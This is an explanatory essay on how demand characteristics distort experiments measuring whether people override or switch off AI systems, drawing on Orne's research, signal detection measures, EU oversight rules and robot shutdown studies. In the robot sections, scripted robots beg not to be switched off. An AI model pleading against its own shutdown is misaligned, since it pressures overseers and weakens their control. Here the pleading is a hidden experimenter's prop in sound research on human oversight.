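# Demand characteristics in studies of whether people override AI

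## What override studies measure and why motives matter

An override study is an experiment in which people work with an AI system or a robot and researchers record whether they stop it, correct it, refuse what it proposes or switch it off. These studies matter because hospitals, employers and carmakers that hand a task to an AI system often keep a person beside it as a safeguard, which works only if that person acts when the system goes wrong. But participants know they are in an experiment, and some of what they do may be cooperation with what they think the researchers want. Researchers who mistake that cooperation for vigilance or trust will misjudge how supervisors behave at work.

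An override is any act by which a person halts, corrects or rejects what an AI system is doing or proposes to do, or switches the system off. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a driver who halts a self-parking car while a group of preschoolers walks past, then lets it continue. A warehouse manager may correct the quantity in an order that an AI system has drawn up, or reject the order altogether. Herrmann does not list emergency shutdowns as interventions, because he defines an intervention as temporary and leaving the AI able to resume. Temporary interventions and shutdowns both count as overrides here, though a participant may find it much easier to pause a machine than to shut it down for good.

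Oversight behaviour is the wider term for whatever a person responsible for an AI system does to check it and, where needed, override it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and they count flagging a case or passing it up to someone else as interventions too. Someone who watches a system closely, finds nothing wrong and leaves it alone has done the whole job without overriding anything.

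### What researchers count

The crudest measure is whether the participant overrides the AI at all. Researchers who study robots often also measure how long a person hesitates before acting. Hesitation is hard to interpret because a slow press of the button may come from reluctance, from a last check that something really is wrong, or from not being sure which button to press.

Where an AI system makes many proposals in a row, researchers can work with rates, and two of them are easy to confuse. The rejection rate is the share of all AI proposals, good and bad, that people turn down. The detection rate is the share of faulty or dangerous proposals that people turn down. Suppose an AI system makes 100 proposals and 10 of them are faulty. One overseer rejects 9 of the faulty ones and 1 of the 90 sound ones. Another rejects 1 faulty proposal and 9 sound ones. Both have a rejection rate of 10%,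 but the first has a detection rate of 90% and the second a detection rate of 10%. In general, if p is the share of proposals that are faulty, D the detection rate and F the share of sound proposals that the overseer wrongly rejects, then

rejection rate = pD + (1 − p)F

so a rejection rate alone reveals neither D nor F.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, like that of a radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. This approach distinguishes a person's ability to tell faulty proposals from sound ones from their readiness to say "faulty" when in doubt. A detection rate combines the two, so a person who rejects everything has a perfect rate without discriminating at all. The standard index of the ability to discriminate is d′ = z(D) − z(F), where D is the proportion of faulty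 proposals rejected, F is the proportion of sound proposals rejected, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

Results also depend on which cases a study counts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect AI advice, and includes only cases in which the person's own first decision differed from the AI's. This restriction is reasonable because a participant who had already made the same mistake as the AI sees nothing to override, so it would be unfair to count that case as deference. But a rate calculated this way will not match one calculated over every faulty proposal, even for the same people doing the same task.

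The name "detection rate" is slightly misleading, because the measure counts how often participants reject a fault, not how often they notice one. A participant who spots a fault and lets it pass gets the same score as one who wasn't paying attention.

### One act, several motives

Imagine a participant who spends a paid hour in a university laboratory supervising an AI agent that issues refunds for an online shop. A red button on her screen stops the agent. After twenty minutes it begins to refund some customers twice. She leaves it running until the session ends, and the researchers record that she did not override it. At least five motives fit what she did:

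- She trusts the AI. She sees the double refunds and supposes that the agent has information she lacks.
- She is not paying attention. The first twenty minutes were dull, and her mind has wandered.
- She feels sympathy for the machine. The agent has been chatting with her pleasantly, and stopping it seems unkind.
- She believes that nothing is at stake. As far as she can tell there is no shop, there are no customers, and nobody will lose money.
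- She believes that the researchers want the agent left on. They built it, they seemed proud of it, and stopping it might spoil their session.

Only some of these motives would still affect her in a job. Misplaced trust would, and so would boredom, which would probably be worse because a shift lasts longer than an hour. Sympathy depends on the machine, because a talkative care robot may arouse it where a scheduling program does not. The belief that nothing is at stake would mostly disappear once real customers' money was involved, although an employee who thinks a colleague will catch the error later may reason similarly.

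The researchers' wishes would not matter in the shop, though an employer's wishes might have a similar effect. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, and a clerk under such a target has her own reason to defer to the AI. But the two pressures need not be equally strong or push in the same direction. A manager may want speed, while a participant may think the researcher wants errors caught. Unless both pressures are measured, nobody can use deference in the laboratory to estimate deference at work.

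Overrides are as ambiguous about motive as failures to override. Herrmann describes a plant operator who ignores an AI system's warning that a pump needs replacing. She has a spare ready and wants to see whether the prediction comes true. In a table of results, she would appear to have rejected the AI's advice, and a reader might wrongly take her for a sceptic.

The same ambiguity arises outside the laboratory. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him and a marked stop button, but nobody pressed it. He died ten days later. Two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so not wanting to help cannot explain every rider's failure to press the button. Video shows what the riders did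 but not why. An experimenter can learn more about people's reasons by varying the circumstances and observing what changes, but only if the experiment does not give participants a new motive.

### How a study can push people either way

Demand characteristics, a term from Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), are the cues from which participants infer a study's purpose or what the researchers expect of them. A demand effect is the change in behaviour that those cues cause.

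Cues to a study's hypothesis don't always lead participants to confirm it. Corneille and Lush (2023) distinguish a participant's awareness of the hypothesis from the motivation to comply with it. A participant may guess the hypothesis and not care whether it is confirmed, or may want to help but guess wrong, which still alters the result but not in the direction the researchers intended.

It is hard to tell whether demand characteristics raise or lower the override rate, because the direction depends on how a study is presented. Suppose two studies use the same refund agent. In the first, the recruitment notice asks for people to "catch AI mistakes", the practice round contains an obvious error, and the red button sits in the middle of the screen. A cooperative participant will look for something to stop. In the second, the notice asks for help in trying out a new assistant, the instructions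 describe how much time it saves, and the session ends with a satisfaction questionnaire. The same participant will tend to let the agent work. Knowing that participants like to please is therefore not enough to show whether a published override rate is too high or too low. A critic has to look at what the participants in that particular study saw and heard.

Counting wrongly rejected proposals helps with part of this. Suppose that, without any cue, an overseer rejects 6 of 10 faulty proposals and 9 of 90 sound ones. A hint that the study is about catching errors makes her more suspicious of everything, and she now rejects 8 of the 10 and 22 of the 90. Her detection rate has risen from 60% to 80%, but her d′, which measures how well she tells faulty proposals from sound ones, is about 1.5 in both cases. She has only become readier to reject proposals, which a researcher can see only by reporting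 both rejection rates. But the hint might instead make her concentrate harder. Then d′ would rise and the improvement would be real while it lasted, but the researcher could not tell from these figures that it would not last in her everyday work.

However, people's reactions to a researcher are sometimes part of what a study is meant to measure. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on how people use AI advice, uses the economist Daniel Zizzo's distinction between cues about what the task is and social pressure from the experimenter. The researchers limited the cues by showing each participant only one version of the experiment, so that participants had nothing to compare it with. They wanted to study the social pressure, so a team member hosted a video call to give participants someone who could form an opinion of them. Similarly, people's response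 to an onlooker is relevant to a study of how they supervise an AI system while a superior watches, but it interferes with a study of what they do alone on a night shift.

Researchers who study people and computers have tended to worry less about demand characteristics than psychologists do. Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025), in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, attribute this to a belief that computerised procedures are immune to some of an experimenter's influence. Using a computer can remove cues such as the experimenter's tone of voice, but participants can still pick up cues from a recruitment notice or a large red button.

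### Why the answer matters for oversight rules

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and AI built into certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers disregard, override or reverse an output, and interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

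Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to take effect in stages up to August 2027. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates, also given in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

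Article 14 requires that overseers be able to act, but it does not ensure that they are willing to. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This does not ensure willingness either, because a person can have all of these and still choose not to intervene.

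Recent accounts of oversight include the overseer's willingness to do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. Causal power is the ability to make a difference, which an overseer lacks if the stop button is broken. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation and what would help. Self-control is the capacity to choose an action and carry it through. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, and someone unwilling to make the effort is ineffective even if they meet the other three conditions. Gaube and colleagues also include willingness, which they explain as tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility, among the things that make an overseer able to intervene. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive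 impact on outcomes.

The refund participant's motive determines which of these conditions she failed to meet, if any, and what would help. If she trusted the agent too much, she lacked epistemic access, and better information about its errors might help. If her mind wandered, the problem was self-control, since *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* puts inattention caused by dull work in that category, and her employer should redesign the shift. If she sympathized with the machine, she had a conflict of intentions, and a less personable agent might help. But if she left the agent running because no customer could lose money, or because she thought the researchers wanted it on, she may have met all four conditions for a real job. An employer who retrained her because of this result would then be trying to fix a problem that only the experiment had caused.

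## Orne's argument about cooperative research subjects

Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. To test this, he needed a task that people who were not hypnotized would refuse or soon abandon, but he could not find one.

### People who would not stop

In the trials that Orne reported in 1962, each participant received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and had to add up neighbouring numbers, 224 additions to a sheet. The experimenter took away the participant's watch and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. Orne's team then made the task worse by having participants pick up a card after each sheet. Every card had the same instruction, to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. Participants still tended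 to work for several hours without much sign of annoyance. Afterwards they said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

These were informal trials with three or four people in each group and no risk of injury. In *Social control in the psychological experiment* (1965), Orne and Evans used tasks that looked dangerous. Earlier researchers had reported that hypnotised people would reach for a venomous snake, pull a coin out of concentrated acid with bare fingers and throw acid at an assistant, while people who were awake recoiled. Orne and Evans repeated the procedure in Sydney with six hypnotised students and six "simulators", students who did not respond to hypnosis and had to fool the hypnotist by pretending to be hypnotised. Orne, who played the hypnotist, did not know who was pretending. An invisible glass screen protected participants from the snake, and the experimenters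 swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid before anyone threw it. The acid around the coin was real, but participants put their hands in soapy water immediately afterwards.

Five of the six hypnotised students did every task. The sixth became so upset at a harmless lizard that the experimenters never reached the dangerous tasks with her. All six simulators complied. Orne treated another six students, who were awake, as if he took their obedience for granted. Five of them attempted both acid tasks, though two of the five refused to handle the snake. So hypnosis was not necessary for compliance. The experimenter's manner seems to have made more difference. With a further six students, Orne phrased the requests more as questions and hinted that he expected a refusal. Three of them tried to pick up the snake, but only one took out the coin and threw the acid. Faculty colleagues who saw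 the tasks informally all refused to do any of them.

These figures are imprecise because each group had only six people. Orne and Evans also admitted that Orne had pressed some of the students harder than he intended. He did so in groups that he expected to refuse, so the extra pressure would have reduced the difference between groups.

In interviews, nearly all the students who had complied said they had felt safe. They supposed that someone had milked the snake of its venom, or that the assistant would duck. One thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. They reasoned, correctly, that responsible scientists would not let anyone come to harm. A participant in an override study who watches an AI system do something alarming can reason the same way. Even with no wish to please the researchers, she may leave it running because she is sure they have made it harmless.

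### The argument in four premises

Orne thought that participants wish to please, or at least to be useful. In his account, volunteers share the researchers' hope that the study will contribute to science, and each wants to be a "good subject", who helps the study succeed by doing what its hypothesis seems to require. Participants often asked him at the end of a session, "Did I ruin the experiment?" They therefore work out what the study is supposed to show and behave accordingly, mostly without consciously deciding to. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979), Orne wrote that every study is really two experiments, the one the researcher has in mind and the one participants believe they are in.

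Applied to overrides, the argument has four premises:

1. Participants pick up cues about what the study is for.
2. They want to help it succeed.
3. They can change the behaviour that the researchers are measuring.
4. Their motive for doing so is absent, or different, outside the study.

Participants who pick up cues form a theory about the study, but the theory need not affect what they do. If they also want to help the researchers, it gives them a reason to act one way rather than another. If they can act on that reason, the cues partly determine the override rate, and the researchers may attribute the result to the wrong cause. For example, a robot's pleading might appear to make people more sympathetic when it has only alerted them that the researchers are interested in sympathy.

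To show that people would behave differently at work, a critic also needs the premise about their motives outside the study. That premise is the hardest to establish.

### Whether participants work out the purpose

Orne's best evidence that researchers give participants unintended cues came from research on sensory deprivation, in which volunteers spend long periods cut off from sights and sounds. In *Communication by the total experimental situation* (1973), Orne recalled that people showed signs of breakdown later in longer studies: after about ten days in two-week studies, five days in one-week studies, 16 hours in 24-hour studies, and six hours in eight-hour studies. The researchers said they had not told participants how long the isolation would last. But when Orne tried to set up his own study, he found that an assistant could not book anyone without revealing its length, if only by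 mentioning that the job paid $2 an hour and $20 in all.

Orne and a colleague, Karl Scheibe, then ran the experiment without the deprivation. Participants signed forbidding release forms, learned that they could press a red "panic button" to get out, and sat for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. Ten control participants also spent four hours there, but they had no button and knew that they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant at the 10% level. Because Orne and Scheibe changed several cues together, nobody can tell how much the button contributed. Still, researchers who give participants a red stop button have reason to consider how participants interpret it.

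Participants can also misread cues about what a study is testing. Orne described a conditioning experiment in which people could avoid electric shocks by moving a lever. Some never learned to, and were shocked repeatedly. The recruitment and the first part of the procedure had emphasized how much shock they could stand, so they thought the researchers were testing their endurance. Once the instructions mentioned that participants could learn to avoid the shocks, everyone learned quickly. Anyone who had counted lever movements in the original version would have concluded that these people were slow learners.

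A sleep researcher told Orne a story that is an even closer parallel to a missed override. A participant lay awake for most of the night with a mouse in his bed, but each time the researcher asked, he said that everything was fine. Towards morning he asked whether the mouse was really not part of the experiment.

Corneille and Lush therefore distinguish between participants who know the hypothesis, those who are wrong about it, and those who have no hypothesis in mind. When participants make different wrong guesses, they mostly add noise to an override rate, but a wrong guess that most participants share will bias it. Orne thought it inconceivable that participants would form no view about a study's purpose, and his examples make that easy to believe. However, the examples do not show that participants in any particular override study guessed what its researchers hoped to find.

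### Whether they want to help

Participants' willingness to keep adding numbers for hours is weaker evidence of helpfulness than it seems. Orne's team wanted them to quit, so by continuing they worked against the study's aim. They may have been trying to help and misjudged that aim, but they may equally have been obedient or wanted to seem persistent. Following an experimenter's explicit instructions also differs from supplying evidence for an unstated hypothesis. The supervisor of a faulty AI agent usually has to decide for herself whether to stop it, so her position is not much like that of a participant told to keep adding.

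Nichols and Maner (2008), in *The good-subject effect*, tested the wish to help more directly. Before the session, an accomplice told each of 100 participants the study's supposed hypothesis. Participants tended to behave in ways that confirmed it, though the extent depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. The result shows that some people help when they know the hypothesis, but it cannot show how often people work it out for themselves and act on it, because the accomplice had told them.

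Psychologists have proposed three other roles besides the good subject. They lead to different predictions for the refund supervisor who thinks that the researchers want their agent left on:

| Role | What the participant wants | What she does about the double refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Good | To help the study succeed | Leaves the agent running |
| Faithful | To follow the instructions and ignore her suspicions about the purpose | Stops the agent if the instructions call for it |
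| Apprehensive | To look competent and normal | Stops the agent if ignoring the error would look careless |
| Negativistic | To spoil a study that she resents | Stops the agent |

Orne thought that participants who become fully aware of what a researcher expects tend to act against that expectation in order to be honest, which would make an obvious cue less dangerous than a subtle one. He accepted that people worry about how psychologists judge them. He had never seen resentful participants in his own laboratory, which he attributed to how it recruited and treated people. He also warned that most of his experience was with true volunteers, and that students required to take part for a course may behave differently.

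Christensen (1981), in *Positive Self-Presentation*, reviewed the attempts to validate the four roles, found no conclusive support for any of them, and proposed that participants mainly want to present themselves well. When participants can tell that a study is about catching AI mistakes, those who want to look good and those who want to help will both look for mistakes, so the override rate cannot distinguish Orne's account from Christensen's. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher would have to make the two motives conflict, for instance by seeming proud of an agent that then makes an obvious error.

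### Whether they can change what the researchers measure

Participants who want to change the override rate can do so, because anyone can press a stop button or refrain from pressing it. But they may not be able to tell faulty proposals from sound ones, even if they want to. A participant who knows nothing about X-rays, for example, will not spot a misread scan, however eager she is to help. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, was relatively unconcerned about demand characteristics in experiments that measure people's best performance.

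People can always do worse than their best, though. Orne described experiments that compared people's physical performance under hypnosis and awake. Participants who were hypnotised first performed much better under hypnosis than awake. Those who started awake did nearly as well as hypnotised participants, and hypnosis then added little. He concluded that the people who began with hypnosis later held back, "at some level", because they could see what the comparison was for. Similarly, if researchers ask people to supervise an AI system first with a new warning display and then without it, the supervisors may become less attentive in the second half, which would make the display look better than it is. A participant who wants to help can lower her d′ (the index of how well an overseer discriminates) as much as she likes, although her knowledge and effort limit how far she can raise it.

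Participants' reports of their feelings are even easier to shift, and the participants need not be lying. Corneille and Lush list three ways that participants can meet what a situation seems to require. They can fake the response, imagine the experience, or exert "phenomenological control", which means bringing about the expected experience without any sense of doing so on purpose. Suppose a refund supervisor says afterwards that she trusted the agent. If she was faking, she never trusted it, and she might admit this on an anonymous questionnaire. If the researchers' warm introduction made her feel real trust, she will report it honestly on any questionnaire, and it may well be why she left the agent alone. The trust would still be a demand effect, since a cooler introduction would not have produced it. However, an employer who introduces the agent just as warmly may produce the same trust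 in the shop.

### Whether the motive exists outside the study

Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, came close to testing this directly. They told 17 hypnotised students and 14 simulators that for the next 48 hours they would touch their foreheads whenever they heard the word "experiment". The researchers had a secretary say the word in conversation in the waiting room, twice as each student left on the first day and once when they returned on the second. No simulator responded to her on the second day, but when the experimenter used the word casually in the corridor moments later, all but one touched their foreheads. Five of the hypnotised students responded to the secretary on both days.

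The simulators stopped simulating almost exactly when they thought the experiment had ended. If participants watch an AI system closely only for a researcher's benefit, they could stop just as abruptly when they go back to work. But the simulators had been explicitly told to fool one particular man, so they had no reason to perform for his secretary. Ordinary volunteers have a vaguer wish to do well, which may last longer. The secretary was also the only observer in the waiting room, and she knew which group some of the students belonged to.

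People can also have the opposite motive outside the laboratory, as in a lie detection case from Orne's 1969 chapter. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, students who were told that the machine had caught them lying became harder to catch on the next trial. Going by this result, police interrogators should have avoided showing suspects that the machine worked, but they made a point of doing so. Orne and Lawrence Gustafson interviewed students and found that many believed only habitual liars could beat a lie detector. A student who didn't see herself as a habitual liar would therefore want the machine to catch her, unlike a guilty suspect.

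Gustafson and Orne then made one group of students want to be caught, by telling them that the machine fails only with psychopaths and habitual liars, and another group want to escape detection, by telling them that highly intelligent and mature people can sometimes beat it. After the first trial they told half of each group, at random, that the machine had caught them, and the other half that it had not. On the second trial, students who had got the outcome they wanted, whichever it was, gave weaker skin responses and were harder to detect. The others gave stronger responses. A suspect hopes to escape detection, so telling him that the machine has caught him should make him easier to read, as the interrogators assumed. The earlier finding therefore fits students who want to be caught, but not suspects. Even the skin response, which Orne said people often wrongly assume to be outside voluntary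 control, depended on what the students hoped for.

Orne also drew a second comparison with ordinary life, though only as an illustration. He suggested that a secretary asked to type a perfect letter, proofread it and tear it up would quit after two or three rounds. He thought participants differ from her less in motivation than in how well they can judge a request. An employee can usually tell whether a request makes sense, while a participant has to assume that the experimenter has his reasons. The same probably applies to overrides. A clerk who has handled refunds for years knows that paying a customer twice is a mistake, but a participant who first saw the system twenty minutes ago may think, like the man with the mouse, that someone put the mistake there on purpose.

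Orne concluded from these cases that when demand characteristics strongly affect behaviour, researchers can predict behaviour only in situations with the same kind of demand characteristics. He gave the example of hypnosis, where patients bring much the same expectations to a hypnotherapist as students bring to the laboratory, so some results may carry over even if expectations produced them. A later definition by Orne and Whitehouse, which Corneille and Lush adopt, extends demand characteristics to any social context with its own cues and mutual expectations, which includes therapy and would also include a workplace.

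This allows a defense of override studies. The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher use the term "engaged followership" for people's cooperation with institutions whose aims they share. They developed the idea largely to explain Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Orne had similarly traced research participants' compliance to their identification with the goals of science. A clerk might approve an AI system's proposals quickly because her employer wants speed and she wants the business to do well. Like Orne's participants, she has worked out her institution's aims and is helping to advance them. If this is why overseers approve proposals at work, a researcher who removes cooperation from the laboratory also removes part of what she set out to study.

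Some simple arithmetic shows how far the reply goes. Let B be the detection rate when nobody's wishes affect the overseer, s the shift that the study's cues cause, and w the shift that the employer's expectations cause. Then

laboratory rate − workplace rate = (B + s) − (B + w) = s − w

If B is 60%, a study that is obviously about catching errors adds 15 points, and a speed target at work subtracts 20, then the laboratory rate is 75% and the workplace rate is 40%. The study therefore overestimates the workplace rate by 35 points. If the researchers remove every cue, they record 60%, which is still 20 points too high. If they instead replace the cues with the same pressure for speed that the clerk feels, they record the correct rate of 40%, even though the demand effect is now 20 points rather than 15.

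The reply therefore holds when the study reproduces the workplace's expectations. For example, if a retailer's own clerks supervise the refund agent under their usual targets, after their usual manager has introduced it, their wish to do what their employer wants is part of what the study should measure. The result would still apply only to companies with similar targets and managers.

This reply fails when participants are cooperating with something that has no counterpart at work. Employers don't hope to find that people hesitate before switching off a pleading robot, so a participant who hesitates in order to please the researchers reveals nothing about a factory. The reply also fails when the two sets of wishes conflict, as in the arithmetic above, or when the clerk does not share her employer's aims. Many clerks go along with a speed target because they need the job. That pressure is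 different from followership, and an appeal to the importance of science will not reproduce it. Finally, the students who reached for the snake complied partly because they trusted the experimenters to keep everyone safe, whereas few clerks can be as sure that a wrong refund will be harmless.

Orne predicted in his 1962 paper that participants who consider an experiment significant would be measurably more motivated than those who think it unimportant. A researcher could run a similar test by comparing clerks who care about the company's success with clerks who do not, giving both groups the same speed target. If only the committed clerks approve faulty proposals, shared aims explain the deference. If both groups do, pay or fear of a reprimand is probably enough to explain it.

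The arithmetic also works only if expectations add to or subtract from a fixed rate, and they may not. Orne cites a trial of the tranquilliser meprobamate in which some of the doctors were sceptical about the drug and others enthusiastic. Patients did better on the drug than on a placebo only if their doctors were enthusiastic. An AI system's persuasive explanations might similarly sway only clerks whose managers praise the system. A neutral experimenter would then find no effect, and a company whose managers praise the system would be wrong to be reassured by that result.

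### Orne's remedies

Orne objected when critics used his work as a reason to abandon experiments. He proposed that researchers recruit some participants as "quasi-controls", who work out or act out what the researchers expect. Researchers can then examine the cues separately from the treatment. He described three methods for doing this.

The simplest check for demand characteristics is the post-experimental inquiry, an interview after the session. The interviewer first asks an open question about what the study was for, then presses for a guess if the participant says she doesn't know. Orne preferred to have someone other than the experimenter conduct the interview. The inquiry can fail because of what he called a "pact of ignorance". A participant who admits to having seen through the study may make her data useless, and the researcher would then have to replace her, so neither is eager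 to pursue the question. Corneille and Lush report that none of the participants who heard the hypothesis from Nichols and Maner's accomplice admitted to knowing it.

The timing of the interview is also a problem. A supervisor who has ignored an AI system's mistakes for an hour may decide afterwards that the study was about trust. Her guess would then be a result of her behaviour, not a cause of it. Researchers can stop some participants early to interview them, but those participants cannot then continue the session, so the study needs many more people.

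In a "non-experiment", people see the room, the equipment and the instructions, and then respond as they think they would if they had gone through the procedure. They have no behaviour of their own to base their answers on. If their answers match the real participants' results, this shows only that the real participants could have guessed what the researchers expected. In Orne's example, people who are merely told that they will get three sleeping capsules can convincingly act drowsy on a concentration test, but the capsules would still put them to sleep if they took them. Similarly, people may correctly predict that they would hesitate to switch off a pleading robot because pleading does make people hesitate.

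Simulators go further and act the part in front of an experimenter who does not know who is pretending. In a robot study, they would never hear the robot plead but would behave as if they had. If they hesitate as long as the real participants, the cues could still explain the hesitation. The results are more persuasive when real participants do something the simulators did not anticipate.

Orne and Evans also used simulators to test whether a staged emergency was convincing. They wanted to see what hypnotised people do when the hypnotist disappears, so they faked a power failure and had the experimenter rush out of the room. Five of six simulators kept up their act for the whole half hour they were alone. They had realised the failure was a trick because the overhead lights stayed on and a recording machine kept running. In a second version, the researchers cut all the lights and stopped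 the machines, and five of six simulators dropped the act as soon as the experimenter left. Researchers who stage an AI malfunction could run the same check. The check is strict, because people who are deceiving an experimenter are quicker to suspect that he is deceiving them, so simulators may notice a trick that ordinary participants would miss.

Orne insisted that no quasi-control can prove that cues caused a result. To prove that, researchers have to change the cues and keep everything else the same, as he and Gustafson did when they told two groups of students different things about the same lie detector.

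## Experiments on switching off or damaging robots

Experiments in which people switch off a robot were mostly designed to find out whether people treat robots as living things, though they look like direct tests of whether people will override a machine. The robots had usually done nothing wrong, so participants had little reason to switch them off except that an experimenter had brought it up.

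### Hesitating before an ordered shutdown

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a talking, cat-like robot. The robot made either clever or poor suggestions, in either an agreeable or a pushy manner. According to the instruction sheet, the study was meant to develop the robot's personality, and participants would have to switch the robot off after the game, which would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie from another room, and the robot began to beg not to be switched off.

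All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off, so the researchers compared how long they took to turn the dial all the way after being given the order. The average was 34.5 seconds for the clever, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds for the pushy one that played badly. Turning the dial took only a second or two, so nearly all of the delay came before they started turning it.

Bartneck and colleagues took the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as partly alive. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (Riddoch and Cross, 2021) reports that Bartneck later acknowledged he had no evidence for this interpretation and had meant it to stimulate discussion.

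Everyone switched the robot off, but this is little evidence that they were willing to, because they had read on a sheet beforehand that they would have to. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* exaggerates when it describes an observing scientist who forced them. The experimenter was in another room and didn't press anyone who delayed.

The difference in hesitation is harder to dismiss as a demand effect. All four groups read the same sheet and received the same order, so those cues alone cannot explain why one group was slower than another. However, the measured time included the robot's pleading, so anyone who politely heard it out would have seemed hesitant, and people may be more willing to hear out a robot that has given them good advice. The groups also had only 8 to 11 people each, and Bartneck and colleagues urged great care with the results.

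### A robot that objects

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, told participants they could switch off a robot, rather than ordering them to. Eighty-five people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. In a two-by-two design, the robot was either sociable, with jokes and talk of its birthday, or businesslike, and at the end it either objected to being switched off or stayed silent.

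According to the cover story, the researchers were testing a new algorithm to improve the robot's interaction with people. They said the cameras were there to catch the robot's mistakes, and that the experimenter had to check a data transfer and could not see or hear the session. In fact, the experimenter was controlling the robot from a separate room. Robot researchers use the term "Wizard of Oz" for a set-up in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous. The experimenter had earlier pointed out the off button in passing, along with several other functions.

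After the second task, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants that the data had to be saved, which might take some time. It added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In the groups where the robot objected, it then cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would stay dark.

Of the 43 people who heard the robot's objection, 13 left it on and the other 30 tried to switch it off. Only one of the 42 people with a silent robot left it on. The gap is 28 percentage points (30% against 2%), although with groups of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 43 points. Whether the robot had been sociable or businesslike did not significantly affect the decision.

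### Sympathy or a hint

Both groups heard the same cover story and the same loudspeaker message, so these cannot explain the gap by themselves. But only one group heard the plea, and it may have affected them in more than one way. It may have made them feel sorry for the robot, but it may also have been a hint that the researchers were interested in sympathy. A participant who took the hint and wanted to help them, or to look kind, had a reason to leave the robot on. Let e be the part of the gap that comes from participants' reactions to the robot itself, and d the part that comes from the hint. Then

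e + d = 28 percentage points

and the experiment reveals only the sum. The hint could even have worked in the opposite direction. Someone who recognises a test may switch the robot off to show that a toy can't fool him. In that case d is negative and the plea itself moved people by more than 28 points.

A hint about the hypothesis can be enough to produce the expected answers. In a thought experiment, Iarygina and colleagues asked people about an illusion in virtual reality that makes an artificial body feel like one's own. People could infer the hypothesis from the design, and they answered in line with it even though they had not experienced the illusion. One way to check for this with the pleading robot would be Orne's "non-experiment", in which people only read a description of the session and say what they would do. If about 30% said they would leave the robot on, the hint might account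 for the whole gap. If hardly anyone did, the demand explanation would look much weaker.

The loudspeaker message probably pushed people towards switching the robot off. Participants rated it on a scale from 1 ("request") to 5 ("free choice"), and the mean was 2.92, close to the midpoint. This mean is misleading because many participants took the message as a polite instruction and many others took it as a real choice. The standard deviation was 1.55, compared with about 1.4 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five points, so the answers must have leaned towards the two ends.

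For participants who understood the message as an instruction, leaving the robot on meant defying the experimenter. This may be one reason why 41 of the 42 people with a silent robot tried to switch it off. Another, suggested by Horstmann and colleagues, is that people are used to turning devices off after use. The researchers published their data, so anyone can check whether the people who left the robot on had mostly understood the message as offering a free choice. But participants rated the message after deciding, and those who had left the robot on had a reason to remember the choice as free.

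The 14 people who left the robot on also explained why, and some gave more than one reason. None of the reasons was about helping the researchers. Eight people felt sorry for the robot, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection.

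The explanations are good evidence against participants knowingly faking sympathy to please the researchers, but weaker evidence against subtler demand effects. Participants would also write that they felt sorry for the robot if they wanted to look kind, or if they felt real pity because the situation seemed to call for it. Corneille and Lush would call the latter phenomenological control.

Participants also failed to confirm much of what Horstmann and colleagues had predicted. The researchers expected people to hesitate longest before switching off a sociable robot that objected. Instead, participants took an average of 14.4 seconds to switch off the objecting robot when it had been businesslike, and 6.2 seconds when it had been sociable. Participants who knew the full hypothesis and wanted to support it would probably not have done this. However, each participant met only one version of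 the robot, so they could not easily have guessed which comparison mattered.

Horstmann and colleagues think the robot's outburst clashed with participants' impression of it as businesslike, so they needed time to make sense of it. If so, the delay reflects puzzlement more than affection, and a puzzled participant is probably also wondering what the study is about.

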